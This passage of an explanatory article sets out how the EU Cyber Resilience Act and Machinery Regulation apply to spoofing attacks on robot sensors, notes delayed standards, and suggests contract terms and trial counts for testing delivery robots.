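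**Robots** in the EU will have to meet two other laws. The Cyber Resilience Act (2024) covers most products that contain software and connect to a device or network. It requires "an appropriate level of cybersecurity based on the risks" and regular security tests. Products must also "protect the integrity of stored, transmitted or otherwise processed data" from unauthorised changes and report any corruption. That duty clearly applies to feed tampering. It applies less clearly to a counterfeit laser pulse, because nobody has altered the data that the sensor produces. The manufacturer may still have to address the pulse under the general cybersecurity duty, if the risk assessment identifies it.

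Manufacturers have had to report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents since 11 September 2026. Most other duties start on 11 December 2027. The fine for breaching the main duties can be up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The second law is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, which covers robots but not ordinary motor vehicles. Three of its duties are relevant:

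- Manufacturers must protect safety-critical software and data against "accidental or intentional corruption".
- Control systems must withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties leading to a hazardous situation", where the circumstances and risks call for it.
- Designers must ensure that "external radiation does not interfere with" the machine's operation.

The last two come closest to a rule against spoofing, since a laser or radio attack is malicious and uses radiation. But the regulation specifies no test signal, distance or permitted error, and it provides for cases where the state of the art does not let a manufacturer meet every objective fully. Published attacks probably make it harder for a manufacturer to argue that a spoofing attempt was unforeseeable.

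The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to the Northern Ireland Assembly. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended it in July 2026 to simplify how it fits with the EU's AI rules, but the Machinery Regulation's essential safety requirements remain fully applicable, according to EUROGIP, a French occupational safety body.

Detailed standards have been slow to arrive. In CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026), manufacturers complained in January that key security duties were unclear and that the relevant standards weren't expected until late 2026. They asked for a delay to match the Cyber Resilience Act. The consultancy IBF Solutions says one of the planned standards is prEN 50742, on protection against corruption.

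Until a standard sets a figure, buyers have to put their own in the contract. For the delivery robot, the contract could require the robot to stop before a false satellite signal moves it more than half a metre off its route, even if the attacker knows the alarm threshold. The contract also has to set the number of trials. If the robot passes 59 independent trials without a failure, the buyer can be 95% confident that it would fail less than about 5% of the time under the conditions tested.
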